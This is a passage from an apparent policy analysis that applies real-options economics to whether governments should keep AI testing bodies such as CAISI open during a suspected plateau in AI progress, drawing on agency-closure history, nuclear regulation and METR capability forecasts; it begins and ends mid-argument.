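IFP wants a larger budget for CAISI, so it has a reason to stress the confusion. Its account still complicates the use of the episode as an argument for keeping a testing body open, because the US had one and the scramble happened anyway. Some of the failure came from problems with access and authority, which more testers would not have fixed.

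The government's attitude then changed quickly. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, including before release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported that the centre had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Later that month the Commerce Department removed the description of the three new agreements from its website without explanation.

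On 2 June the president signed an executive order that expanded voluntary testing but gave important parts of the work to other agencies. The Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency were to develop a classified process for measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks, according to *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), from Senator Ted Budd's office. Ars Technica's *Trump plan to test AI models has a problem* (2026) linked the order to the previous year's staff cuts, which had affected the security teams the order would rely on.

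The public reports stopped in the same month. Officials had told CAISI to pause them while the administration implemented the order, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. At the end of June Budd, a Republican, asked for the reports to resume. In July the centre's next director, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. The head of NIST filled in, and *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that the department expected to name a successor within weeks.

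By late September the careers page of the centre, by then renamed CAISSI, listed six teams and said that none was hiring. In early November ABC News reported that the centre still had no permanent leader, had not resumed publication, and had begun reporting informally to the White House. Some critics feared that reporting to the White House would let politics bias its findings, while other observers thought it could bring more influence and money. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it.

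In about fifteen months, the administration went from preparing to gut the institute to signing new testing agreements through it. The reversal was fast because the institute still had a team to sign them. If NIST had closed the institute in early 2025 and started again after Mythos, it would have signed the first new agreements around January 2027, assuming the pace of 2023 and 2024. In the example, a nine-month gap and one unit of extra money give an R of 7, which is enough for waiting to have its full advantage.

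But the institute never closed, so nobody has observed how hard it would be to rebuild, and the nine months is a guess from a single case. The history also can't show how much harm the missing capacity would have done. It does show that a government can change its mind about AI oversight within two years, and that it may do so after a surprise, when it has the least time to hire and train people.

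### Other capacities that governments lost

Some losses are easy to reverse. The National Science Foundation, which funds much American research, laid off 170 people in February 2025, including AI specialists. After a court ruling in early March, it said it would reinstate 84 of them, according to GZERO Media. They had been gone only for weeks, their agency was still running, and most had probably not settled into new jobs. An AI testing institute that reopened within a month or two might recover just as easily, but an apparent plateau in AI progress that lasted only that long is unlikely to have persuaded anyone to close it.

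The White House's biosecurity staff have been harder to replace. By the end of the Biden administration, up to 30 people there worked on biological threats. The number fell rapidly in 2025, and three former officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer that at times nobody there worked only on biosecurity. The White House also removed everyone from its pandemic preparedness office, then revived the office when Ebola spread in Africa in spring 2026. As concern about AI and biological weapons grew, it relied on a changing group that included a junior fellow without a security clearance and an Air Force doctor. The office came back within a few months at most, but the expertise had not returned a year and a half after the losses began. This account comes mainly from former officials who may regret their own departure, and the White House replied that it was developing policy all along and that the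 Biden-era rules were inadequate.

A government can lose technical knowledge even when it wants to keep it. Fogbank is a classified material that the US made for nuclear warheads until 1989. When the government decided in 2000 to refurbish the warheads, it had kept few records of the process and almost all the experts had left. Engineers developed a new process, but the result did not behave like the original. They eventually discovered that modern purification removed an impurity in the old raw material that had made Fogbank work. Nobody had written this down because the original makers did not know it. In 2009 congressional auditors put the cost of the production problems at about $69m, and the refurbished warheads were about a year late.

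Britain had a similar problem when it ordered a new class of submarines in 1997, after a long gap in design work and heavy job losses at its only submarine yard. The builder had to bring in help from an American company. The first boat, HMS Astute, entered service in 2010, about five years late, and the class went more than £1bn over budget. The gap was only part of the reason, since the yard was also using new design software.

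AI testers are in a better position than either group of engineers. Private companies, universities and other governments also test AI models, so closing one institute would not destroy the knowledge, and a government could hire people who had kept up to date elsewhere. This is a good reason to expect rebuilding to cost less than the submarine case suggests, but it applies less to work that only governments do, such as tests that use secret information about weapons.

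The Office of Technology Assessment shows that a government may never rebuild an institution even when it easily could. The office advised the US Congress on science and technology, and had about 140 staff and cost around $22m a year when Congress stopped funding it in 1995. Congress never repealed the law that created it, so any later Congress could have reopened it by funding it again. More than thirty years later none has, although Congress's auditors expanded their own technology assessment team in 2019.

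This has two possible explanations, with opposite implications for AI oversight. Perhaps members found that they could manage without the office, in which case closing it saved money and the regret was small. Or perhaps its benefits were spread so thinly over many decisions that no member had a strong reason to fight for its return. Economists call it hysteresis when a choice persists after the conditions that caused it have passed. If governments behave like this, the rule above favors closing too much, because it assumes that they rebuild whenever rebuilding is worthwhile. A government that would never rebuild faces a regret of B − c, however small R is.

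These cases also overstate the usual difficulty. Fogbank and Astute are famous because their recoveries went badly, and few people write about an office that closed and reopened without trouble.

### What the budgets imply

The carrying cost is easier to estimate than R. IFP estimated that CAISI would need $26m a year to run basic tests on new American and foreign models and give policymakers a clearer view of the main risks, or $84m a year to do everything the White House had asked of it. IFP based these figures on conversations with people at leading testing organisations and on staffing at bodies such as the British institute. The administration asked Congress for $27m for 2027, close to the lower figure. Obernolte's bill would authorise $20m a year. He proposed an amendment raising this to $100m but withdrew it.

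When R is smaller than B − c, keeping the capacity for another year is worthwhile under the rule if the chance that progress resumes in that year is greater than c/R. The table below uses an R of $1bn and then $200m to show how much the answer depends on R. Both values are assumptions without direct evidence.

| Testing body | Cost per year | Break-even chance if R = $1bn | Break-even chance if R = $200m |
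|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI in 2026 | $15m | 1.5% | 7.5% |
| IFP's limited centre | $26m | 2.6% | 13% |
| IFP's equipped centre | $84m | 8.4% | 42% |
| British institute | about $90m | 9% | 45% |
| US body funded in proportion to the British one | $850m | 85% | never worthwhile |

The last row comes from IFP's calculation of what the US would spend if its testing body took the same share of the government budget as Britain's. IFP uses the figure to show how little the US spends. In a suspected plateau, though, a very large institute is hard to justify as a precaution. Even with an R of $1bn, an official would have to think fast progress was more likely than not to resume within the year to justify one.

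The table uses the same R for every body, which is unrealistic. Closing an $84m centre would remove more than closing a $15m one, and restoring it would take more recruits, so R probably rises with the budget. That would bring the percentages closer together.

The 1.5 per cent break-even chance for CAISI also overstates the case for keeping it, because nobody in the US has to act on the centre's findings. If having CAISI when progress resumes were therefore worth only $100m to the country, nobody would pay $1bn to rebuild it. The regret from closing it would then be $85m ($100m less the $15m running cost), and the break-even chance would rise to about 18 per cent. Giving the centre more authority would lower the break-even chance again.

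## Can keeping oversight also do harm that cannot be undone?

The calculations so far assume that an official who keeps the capacity for another year can close it afterwards. Critics of AI regulation assume instead that government intervention is the step that is hard to reverse, and under that assumption the same theory leads to the opposite recommendation.

### The case for waiting before regulating

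Rinehart (2025) makes this argument in *The Value of Waiting*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. He compares a regulator to a firm with an option to invest. The regulator can issue a rule now, or hold its authority in reserve until it knows more. A rule issued today uses up that flexibility, so its benefits have to exceed its direct costs by at least the value of waiting. Rinehart thinks that a widening gap between law and AI, which people often call dangerous, is often a reason to wait.

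This is Arrow and Fisher's argument with the regulation in place of the dam, and it works only if rules are hard to withdraw. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Real Options Analysis Could Help Improve Regulatory Decisions* offers some evidence that they are. It cites the consulting firm Deloitte's estimate that 67.4 per cent of US regulations have never been updated, and it points to the USA Patriot Act, a 2001 surveillance law with powers that were due to expire in 2005 but that Congress repeatedly extended. The Deloitte figure is weak evidence, because a rule that nobody has changed may be one that nobody wants to change. The Patriot Act is a better example, because Congress made most of the expiring powers permanent in 2006 and let some of the others lapse only in 2020.

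So Rinehart and a defender of AI testing can use the same formula and still disagree, because they disagree about which step is hard to reverse. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, applied the theory to polluted lakes, where the irreversible mistake is a failure to act. Too much sewage may permanently destroy a lake's trout population, but a town can stop treating its sewage if treatment proves unnecessary. The prospect of better information therefore favours early control of pollution, and in general it favours whichever first step leaves more choices open.

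Rinehart's argument is about restrictions, so an official could accept all of it and still keep a testing institute. He says waiting is safe because the US government already has consumer protection law, product recalls and more than 500 federal rules, standards and other documents that relate to AI, and that for existential risks "detection is more important than prevention". He doesn't discuss testing institutes, but a government without testers would struggle to detect much. Gibson and Tang, of the Harvard Kennedy School, take a position between his and that of people who want rules now. They treat AI regulation as an investment with built-in options to delay, expand, revise or abandon it, and they note that using those options requires continuous monitoring.

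### When both choices leave something permanent

Environmental economists have studied what to do when neither choice is fully reversible. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, describes a government that does not yet know how harmful a pollutant is and must choose between cutting emissions now to avoid lasting damage and waiting to buy pollution-control equipment that may prove unnecessary. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, calls the unrecoverable spending a sunk cost and the permanent damage avoided a "sunk benefit". Ordinary cost-benefit analysis ignores both, so it can favor acting too early or too late.

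Robert Pindyck gives a worked example in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (2001). Ending emissions of a pollutant costs $2bn, which the government can't recover. The expected benefit is $2.5bn, so acting now has a net present value of $0.5bn. But in ten years the government will know whether each ton does $10 or $30 of damage a year, which are equally likely. Waiting until then saves $1.330bn on average, because it postpones the spending and half the time avoids it. The extra pollution does $1.243bn of harm, so waiting is better by $87m.

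Pindyck then changes one assumption at a time and finds that the answer depends on how long the damage lasts and how much of the spending can be recovered. If the pollutant disappears from the environment at 1 per cent a year instead of 2 per cent, the harm from waiting rises to $1.492bn, and the government should act at once. It should also act at once if it can get back 90 per cent of the cost by reversing the policy. Acting early then risks less money, so the saving from waiting falls to $0.726bn, which is less than the $0.824bn of harm.

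Pindyck notes that a cost is partly recoverable if it consists of payments that the government can stop, as most of the cost of a testing institute does. Running Britain's AI Security Institute for thirty years would cost about £1.2bn in present value, but closing it after one year would avoid about 95 per cent of that. Restrictions are different, because their main costs fall on firms that redesign products or buy equipment to comply. Dijkstra and van Soest (2003) point out in *Environmental Uncertainty and Irreversible Investments in Abatement Technology* that a government that has required too little investment can require more later, but most of the money spent on excessive investment cannot be recovered.

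Researchers have tried to settle which irreversibility matters more for climate change, wasted equipment or the persistence of greenhouse gases. Pindyck's *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics* (2006) reviews the results. Two studies based on a standard climate model, one by Kolstad, found that the risk of wasted equipment mattered much more, which favours a slower start, but neither included catastrophes. Narain and Fisher's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Global Warming* (1999) let the risk of catastrophe grow with the stock of gas and found that the gas's persistence then had the stronger effect. Pindyck concluded that research had not yet shown whether to act quickly or slowly. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) cites him for the view that permanent damage usually matters more, which goes further than he did.

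According to Pindyck's review, the threat of catastrophe justifies early action only if the action makes catastrophe less likely. By the same reasoning, the threat justifies AI testing only if the findings change what somebody does.

### Harm from restrictions and harm from capacity

The permanent loss critics mention most often is the delay of AI's benefits. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which defends regulation, quotes the legal scholar John McGinnis's objection that rules would obstruct progress that brings "extraordinary benefits". If a licensing rule keeps a useful drug-discovery tool off the market for three years, patients who die in the meantime can never benefit from it. This harm comes from the restriction, and an institute that tests models without power to block them can delay a release only if the company agrees to wait.

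Critics often point to nuclear power. Winter and Bullock support AI oversight, but they concede that calls to regulate speculative AI risks resemble the calls that led to the overregulation of nuclear energy. They say hundreds of thousands of people have probably died early from air pollution that cheaper reactors would have prevented. They offer no cost study, and the size of the loss is open to dispute. American safety rules did make reactors slower and more expensive to build. But from the 1970s, electricity demand also grew more slowly than utilities forecast, interest rates rose, and many projects were badly run. How many of the deaths regulation caused depends on how much each of these factors limited construction, and on what fuel the unbuilt reactors would have replaced.

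Even a modest share would be a serious and permanent harm. The US also lost much of its ability to build reactors. The two reactors completed in Georgia in 2023 and 2024 were about seven years late and cost more than twice the original estimate. An industry that rules have discouraged can therefore be expensive to rebuild, just like a closed testing institute.

A defender of AI testing could reply that this damage came from the power to refuse a licence, not from measuring radiation. That is mostly right, but in the nuclear case the capacity to inspect and the power to restrict are not fully separate. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission both inspects plants and writes the rules, and what it learns can become a rule. After a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, it wrote fire-protection requirements that applied to existing plants. Each such rule may be sensible, but together they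 can make a plant unaffordable.

Winter and Bullock argue that people who want no AI regulation usually expect, at least tacitly, that AI will not become very powerful. They point out that nobody thinks private citizens should be free to buy nuclear weapons. But as evidence of a plateau accumulates, it becomes more reasonable to expect that AI will not become much more powerful, which strengthens Rinehart's case against restrictions. An official might well begin by repealing rules written for more powerful systems.

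Firms and researchers might also move abroad and not return, though there is little evidence that testing or reporting would cause this. Winter and Bullock say that when the Biden administration proposed its reporting rule, the companies concerned did not object to the basic idea, and OpenAI and Anthropic asked mainly for changes to the details and secure handling of their reports. Some leading companies have asked for mandatory audits. Europe's weak technology industry is usually cited as a warning about regulation, but Europe also has less investment capital and a market divided by language, so its experience can't show how much of the weakness comes from rules.

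The companies' concern about security points to a harm that oversight itself can cause. An institute with early access to models may hold trade secrets, details of unreleased systems, and test results that show which models give the most help with a biological weapon. If someone steals these, closing the institute will not recover them. A plateau would probably make the trade secrets less valuable as competitors caught up, but dangerous test results could stay dangerous for as long as people used the models. A government should count this risk against keeping the institute open, and it can reduce the risk by deleting material the institute no longer needs.

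### If a later government cannot close the office

The harm most closely tied to capacity is an office that continues after its purpose has gone. The two-period example can include this. Suppose the news shows that the plateau is real, but there is a chance g that the official is then unable to close the institute and must pay for the second period anyway. This can happen only in the 0.8 of cases where the plateau is real, and it costs 1. Keeping the capacity for now is then worth

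0.4 − 0.8g

which reaches zero at g = 0.5. If closure is impossible (g = 1), the value is −0.4, the same as keeping the capacity regardless, because news that nobody can act on is worth nothing.

An office that survives one attempt to close it may continue for years. If it lasts N unnecessary periods, the loss is 0.8gN. The rule from the discussion of rebuilding costs then becomes: keep the capacity for one more period if

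c + (1 − p) × g × N × c < p × min(R, B − c)

The new term on the left is the expected cost of being unable to stop. The table shows the highest g at which waiting is still worthwhile, first when rebuilding costs so much that nobody would do it (R of 7 or more) and then when R is 6.

| Unnecessary periods if closure fails | Highest g, R of 7 or more | Highest g, R of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 25% |
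| 3 | 17% | 8% |
| 10 | 5% | 2.5% |
| 30 | 1.7% | 0.8% |

These thresholds are somewhat too strict, because the example allows up to thirty periods of waste but only one period of benefit if progress resumes. Even so, they limit how far Bernanke's principle helps the official, since the principle holds only if a government that waits can still close the office next year.

The size of g depends on why a government that could close the office this year might be unable to next year. Government agencies do close, despite the common belief that they never do. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, found that 62 per cent of the US agencies created since 1946 had ended by 1997. But the closures may have been slow. If the typical agency was created 25 years before the study ended, which is only a guess, the rate was about 4 per cent a year. A government that closed unneeded offices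 at that rate would go on paying for each of them for about 25 years on average. The rate for unneeded offices is presumably higher, because many of the agencies in the study still had work to do.

Lewis also found that political turnover was one of the main causes of closure, and that agencies were in most danger when their opponents came to power. The value of the option to close depends on officials acting on what they have learned about AI, but an election can lead to a useful institute being closed or a useless one being kept. Budget pressure may not get useless institutes closed either. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, found that politicians were less likely to close agencies when deficits were high, and attributed this to the cost of closure itself.

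An agency's allies can also make it hard to abolish. *Policy Networks and the US Congressional Efforts to Terminate Four* (2012) compares federal agencies that Congress tried to abolish in the 1980s and 1990s. Congress abolished the regulators of airlines and railways and the Office of Technology Assessment, but the National Endowment for the Arts survived, which the article attributes partly to its lively network of supporters. An AI institute could acquire similar supporters, such as testing contractors or companies that value a government's approval of their products. Rinehart notes that firms often seek regulation to reduce their legal uncertainty, citing Meta's support for a federal law on children's apps.

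So far, the American record suggests a low g for AI testing bodies. Officials prepared to gut the US institute when it was little more than a year old, and the reporting rule ended with the executive order behind it. A stronger legal basis would raise g. *Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (2004), also by Lewis, finds that agencies insulated from presidential control last longer. The House bill to establish the American centre in law would make both hasty and justified closures harder. While these bodies depend on annual budgets and ministerial decisions, a g of 10 or 20 per cent and a delay of a year or two seem plausible. Those figures are guesses, but waiting would still be worthwhile in the example if the rebuilding cost were high. With an R of 6, it would be worthwhile at 10 per cent and two years, or at 20 per cent and one year, but not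 at 20 per cent and two years.

### Whether capacity invites use

An office can also do lasting harm while it is open. Winter and Bullock consider the objection that a government with experts, data and flexible powers may regulate sooner or more harshly than it should. They call this concern legitimate, but reply that the powers they recommend, such as reporting duties, model tests and protection for whistleblowers, are mostly ways of gathering information and do not lend themselves to abuse. Reporting duties could still become burdensome, and employees might use broad whistleblower rules to take trade secrets. Winter and Bullock think good drafting and supervision by elected politicians can control these risks.

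The first part of the reply is convincing for a body like Britain's AI Security Institute. It has no regulatory powers, so a bad test result does harm only if someone else acts on it. But the objection is partly about those other people, because information makes existing powers easier to use, which is the main reason for collecting it. Beyond collecting information, Winter and Bullock want agencies, rather than legislatures, to define which models and companies count as "frontier", so that the definition can keep up with technology. An agency could use that power to extend its rules to firms the legislature never had in mind.

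Supervision by elected politicians is a weaker safeguard, as Winter and Bullock's own example shows. In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, they think the government abused powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish the company for its position in a contract negotiation. The pressure came from the elected administration itself, so White House supervision could hardly have prevented it. Winter and Bullock add that the executive might need to take the same steps quickly in a real emergency, and that the problem can be handled better or worse but not solved. The dispute is poor evidence against testing institutes, though, because the Pentagon relied on procurement powers that would exist without them. Winter and Bullock left wider emergency powers out of their proposals because of dangers like this.

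Even a small effect of this kind could matter, so it isn't enough to reply that abuse is unlikely. Suppose an unnecessary restriction would cost the economy 20 units, or about £1.3bn on the scale of the British institute's budget. If keeping the institute made such a restriction 2 percentage points more likely, the expected loss would be 0.4 units, enough to cancel the whole gain from waiting.

Oversight could also prevent bad rules, since governments that know little about a technology regulate it badly. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100m to train. Winter and Bullock point out that within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model from a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6m. They also expect a well-informed government to respond less harshly in an emergency. Nobody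 has measured whether testers cause more bad rules than they prevent. The balance would probably worsen during a plateau, because an office with few new models to examine has more reason to look for other work, and its managers will find it easier to justify their budget with a wider remit than with a report that nothing has changed.

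## What will be learned about the course of AI progress, and how soon?

In the two-period example, an official who waits always learns the truth after one period, but real governments cannot count on that. The value of waiting depends on how soon new information arrives, how reliable it is, and whether it could change the official's decision.

### Unreliable news and late news

Suppose a panel of experts reports just before the official has to pay for the second period. The panel predicts either fast progress or a lasting plateau, and it is right with probability q whichever of the two is true. The official keeps the institute if the panel predicts fast progress and closes it otherwise. In the 0.2 of cases where progress resumes, the panel foresees it with probability q, and the official gains 7. In the 0.8 of cases where the plateau is real, the panel raises a false alarm with probability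 1 − q, and the official wastes another 1. Waiting is then worth

−1 + 0.2 × 7q − 0.8 × (1 − q) = −1.8 + 2.2q

The value is 0.4 with a perfect panel, as before, but falls to 0.18 at q = 0.9 and to zero at about q = 0.82. A panel that is right 80% of the time is therefore not quite accurate enough to justify another year's budget.

A poor panel may not affect the decision. Suppose q is 0.6 and the panel predicts a plateau. The chance of renewed progress falls from 20 per cent to about 14 per cent, but a 14 per cent chance of a benefit of 8 is still worth more than the 1 it costs to keep the institute. The official would keep the institute whatever the panel predicted, so the report is worth nothing. This is true whenever q is below about 0.64. Between 0.64 and 0.82 the report is worth something, but less than the cost of waiting for it.

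The panel's two possible errors also do different amounts of damage. If the panel misses a resumption, the official loses 7, while a false alarm wastes only 1. Misses matter more even though a plateau is four times as likely as a resumption. For waiting to break even, a panel that never misses a resumption can raise a false alarm in up to half of all plateaus, while one that never raises a false alarm can miss only about 29 per cent of resumptions.

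If the evidence takes two periods to arrive, the official must pay twice before learning anything. Waiting is then worth −2 + 0.2 × 7 = −0.6, so closing at once is better. Waiting is worthwhile only if perfect information arrives within 1.4 periods, or about 17 months if a period is a year. This limit assumes the institute does nothing useful in the meantime. If its tests help against cyberattacks by existing models, the limit is longer.

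### Two plateau claims and what became of them

Two recent claims that AI was levelling off give some idea of how quickly such questions get settled.

In November 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported similar trouble at Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, had levelled off. Companies had long relied on those gains. Apart from Sutskever's judgment, the evidence came mostly from unnamed people who told reporters about models that outsiders could not examine.

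Six months later, the narrow claim about pre-training looked reasonable, since OpenAI had released Orion as GPT-4.5, which was expensive and only modestly better than its predecessors. But the broader conclusion that AI was levelling off looked wrong, because companies had begun training models to reason at length before answering. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, OpenAI's o3 raised the best score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, from 2 per cent to 24 per cent. OpenAI had announced o3 in December 2024, about six weeks after the first reports of a plateau.

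The nonprofit evaluator METR reports a model's "time horizon", the length of the tasks it completes half the time, judged by how long they take a human expert. METR's first estimates rose from 56 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, to 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November.

The other claim followed the release of GPT-5 in August 2025. Many people had expected a leap, and Cal Newport asked in The New Yorker what would happen if AI did not get much better. Measurements at the time gave this little support. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, listed METR's time horizons as 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, 1 hour 50 minutes for the previous leader and 1 hour 32 minutes for o3. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, noted that the year had brought no very large jumps,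 but that time horizons were doubling about every 135 days, compared with 185 days in 2024. The disappointment came mostly from high expectations. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), who hold that AI will change society gradually, warned in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that readers whom GPT-5 had nudged towards this view might have misunderstood it.

Within six months the evidence against a plateau was strong. In January METR (2026) revised its set of tasks and raised its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon from 138 minutes to 214. People had been disappointed by a model whose time horizon was about 55 per cent longer than they thought, and it took five months to find out. In February METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra (2026) had forecast in January that the best time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By 5 March, when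 she wrote *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative.

One commenter in the LessWrong thread doubted that any model in 2025 would reach eight times GPT-5's time horizon of 25 minutes at 80 per cent reliability. He was right about 2025, but in April 2026 METR's figure reached three hours, about seven times GPT-5's, though on the revised tasks. The speed-up that METR later found at Anthropic began in October 2025, about two months after the disappointment.

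In both cases, a careful reader could have rejected the plateau claim after about six months, well within the example's 17-month limit. But both claims were false, and a true one would take longer to establish, because confirming a plateau requires months without progress, while a single model release can show in a day that there isn't one. Suppose a slowdown is equally likely to be temporary or lasting, and a temporary one has an even chance of ending in any six-month period. After a year without renewed progress, there is still a 20 per cent chance that the slowdown is temporary. After two years, the chance is about 6 per cent.

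### How good the forecasts were

An official who suspects that AI progress has plateaued would probably ask forecasters. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts, including his own, with what happened. The general public and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and AI company leaders slightly overestimated it.

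| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% reliability | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90bn by end of 2026 | $100bn by July 2026 |
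| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Forecasters were right about some things. Most of them, including Todd, expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there have been none. In Epoch AI's survey of predictions for 2025, the median forecast for FrontierMath, a mathematics test, was 40 per cent, and the result was 40.7 per cent. Forecasts were also fairly close on tests of software engineering and computer use. The exception was Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where the median forecast was 62 per cent and the best model reached 82 per cent, an underestimate that matters to people preparing for cyberattacks.

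The two records are compatible because Epoch's respondents were looking one year ahead, while most of Todd's examples looked further, into a period when progress sped up. Todd says that early in 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast a pace halfway between the old and new trends. Forecasters who rely on past trends will predict too little progress when it accelerates and too much when it stalls. Forecasts were too optimistic in the 1960s, when the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. So the latest record does not show that forecasters always underestimate AI.

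The official only needs to know whether fast progress will continue, a yes-or-no question that is easier than most of those in the table. Forecasters missed FrontierMath's 2026 score by a wide margin, but nearly all of them would have given the official the right answer. A reliability above 0.82 on this question seems possible a year ahead, though nobody has tested it in a plateau, because there has not been one since such records began.

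### What current measures would show in a real plateau

If AI progress continues at its late-2026 pace, the information gained by waiting another year has almost no value, because no plausible finding would make it sensible to wind down oversight. Measures of progress would matter to this decision if they started to flatten.

In METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that the best models now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. At that pace, it should quadruple in a little over seven months. If progress stopped today, the best time horizon next summer would be a quarter of what the trend predicts.

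A fourfold shortfall would be hard to spot from a single model, because each model's estimate is very uncertain. The 95 per cent interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range that covers about 13 months of progress at the current pace. Trends are more reliable than individual estimates, because errors in the tasks affect all the models in a similar way. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent, while a plausible systematic error could change the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. An official should therefore see no gain across several releases from different companies before concluding that progress has plateaued.

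Test scores can also level off while models are still improving. METR has warned since May on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that readings above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it then used. If a test has too few hard tasks, stronger models all score near the top and are hard to tell apart. After a score of 94 per cent on FrontierMath, the next model can gain at most 6 percentage points, however good it is. Evaluators can add harder tasks, but this changes the measured trend. When METR revised its tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

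Time horizons can also be a misleading measure of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated METR's results and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A trend could slow as models move past a range where longer tasks are barely harder, even if the underlying improvement were steady.

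Fitting a curve that levels off doesn't solve these problems. METR explains that the early part of such a curve looks just like exponential growth, so small differences in the data lead to very different estimates of where it will level off. Forecasters can detect a plateau in the data only once it has begun.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that scores for Anthropic's models since October 2025 had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that other analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current speed-up to AI assistance, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would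 prevent further speed-up over the next year.

A stall would be slow to show up in an average like this. If Anthropic's progress ran at double speed for six months and then stopped, the average for the year would equal the old normal pace. A change in how much AI helps the researchers might be an earlier sign. Cotra (2026) estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that AI must make Anthropic's researchers roughly ten times as productive to double the overall pace, because experiments also need computing power and good ideas become harder to find. In her model, the help has to keep growing to sustain the new pace. If it stopped growing, progress would slow even though researchers were still working much faster than before. But outsiders could not easily tell that this had happened, because doing so depends on the kind of internal evidence that Anthropic redacted.

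Epoch's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score, so it is less sensitive to the ceiling of any single test. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives scores of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Early in a plateau, new models would cluster around the existing record instead of raising it. But GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on mathematics while scoring 164 on software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. Progress could therefore stop in one field and continue in another, and an official could not conclude from a flat overall score that hacking ability had stopped improving.

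Other researchers doubt that benchmarks closely track useful ability. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six leading models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares benchmark extrapolations with OpenAI's and Google's data on how their staff use AI. At 80 per cent reliability, the extrapolated task lengths are 33 times those in OpenAI's data and 41 times those in Google's. He adds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted.

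If Naam is right, AI's practical usefulness could level off while benchmark scores keep rising. This matters a great deal to an official forecasting tax revenue, but less to one worried about cyberattacks. Most office work is messy and depends on judgment, while an attempt to break into a computer either succeeds or fails, much like a benchmark task. Benchmarks are therefore probably the better guide to the risk of cyberattacks, and a government shouldn't close its testing institute because AI assistants have stopped improving at office work.

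### Warning time

If a government closes its institute and AI progress resumes, the government needs to find out early enough to rebuild. Warning time is the interval between the first reliable sign of renewed progress and when the government needs oversight. If warning time is at least as long as rebuilding takes, closing early costs little more than the money spent on rehiring, but if it is shorter, the government cannot rebuild in time.

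The earlier calculation of the rebuilding cost R assumed no warning. It put the extra money at 1 unit and the harm at two-thirds of a unit per month without oversight. With warning, the harm lasts only as long as rebuilding continues after the warning period ends. The table shows the value of keeping the institute for one more period minus the value of closing it now, so a negative number means that closing is better.

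| Warning time | Rebuilding takes 6 months | 9 months | 12 months | 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
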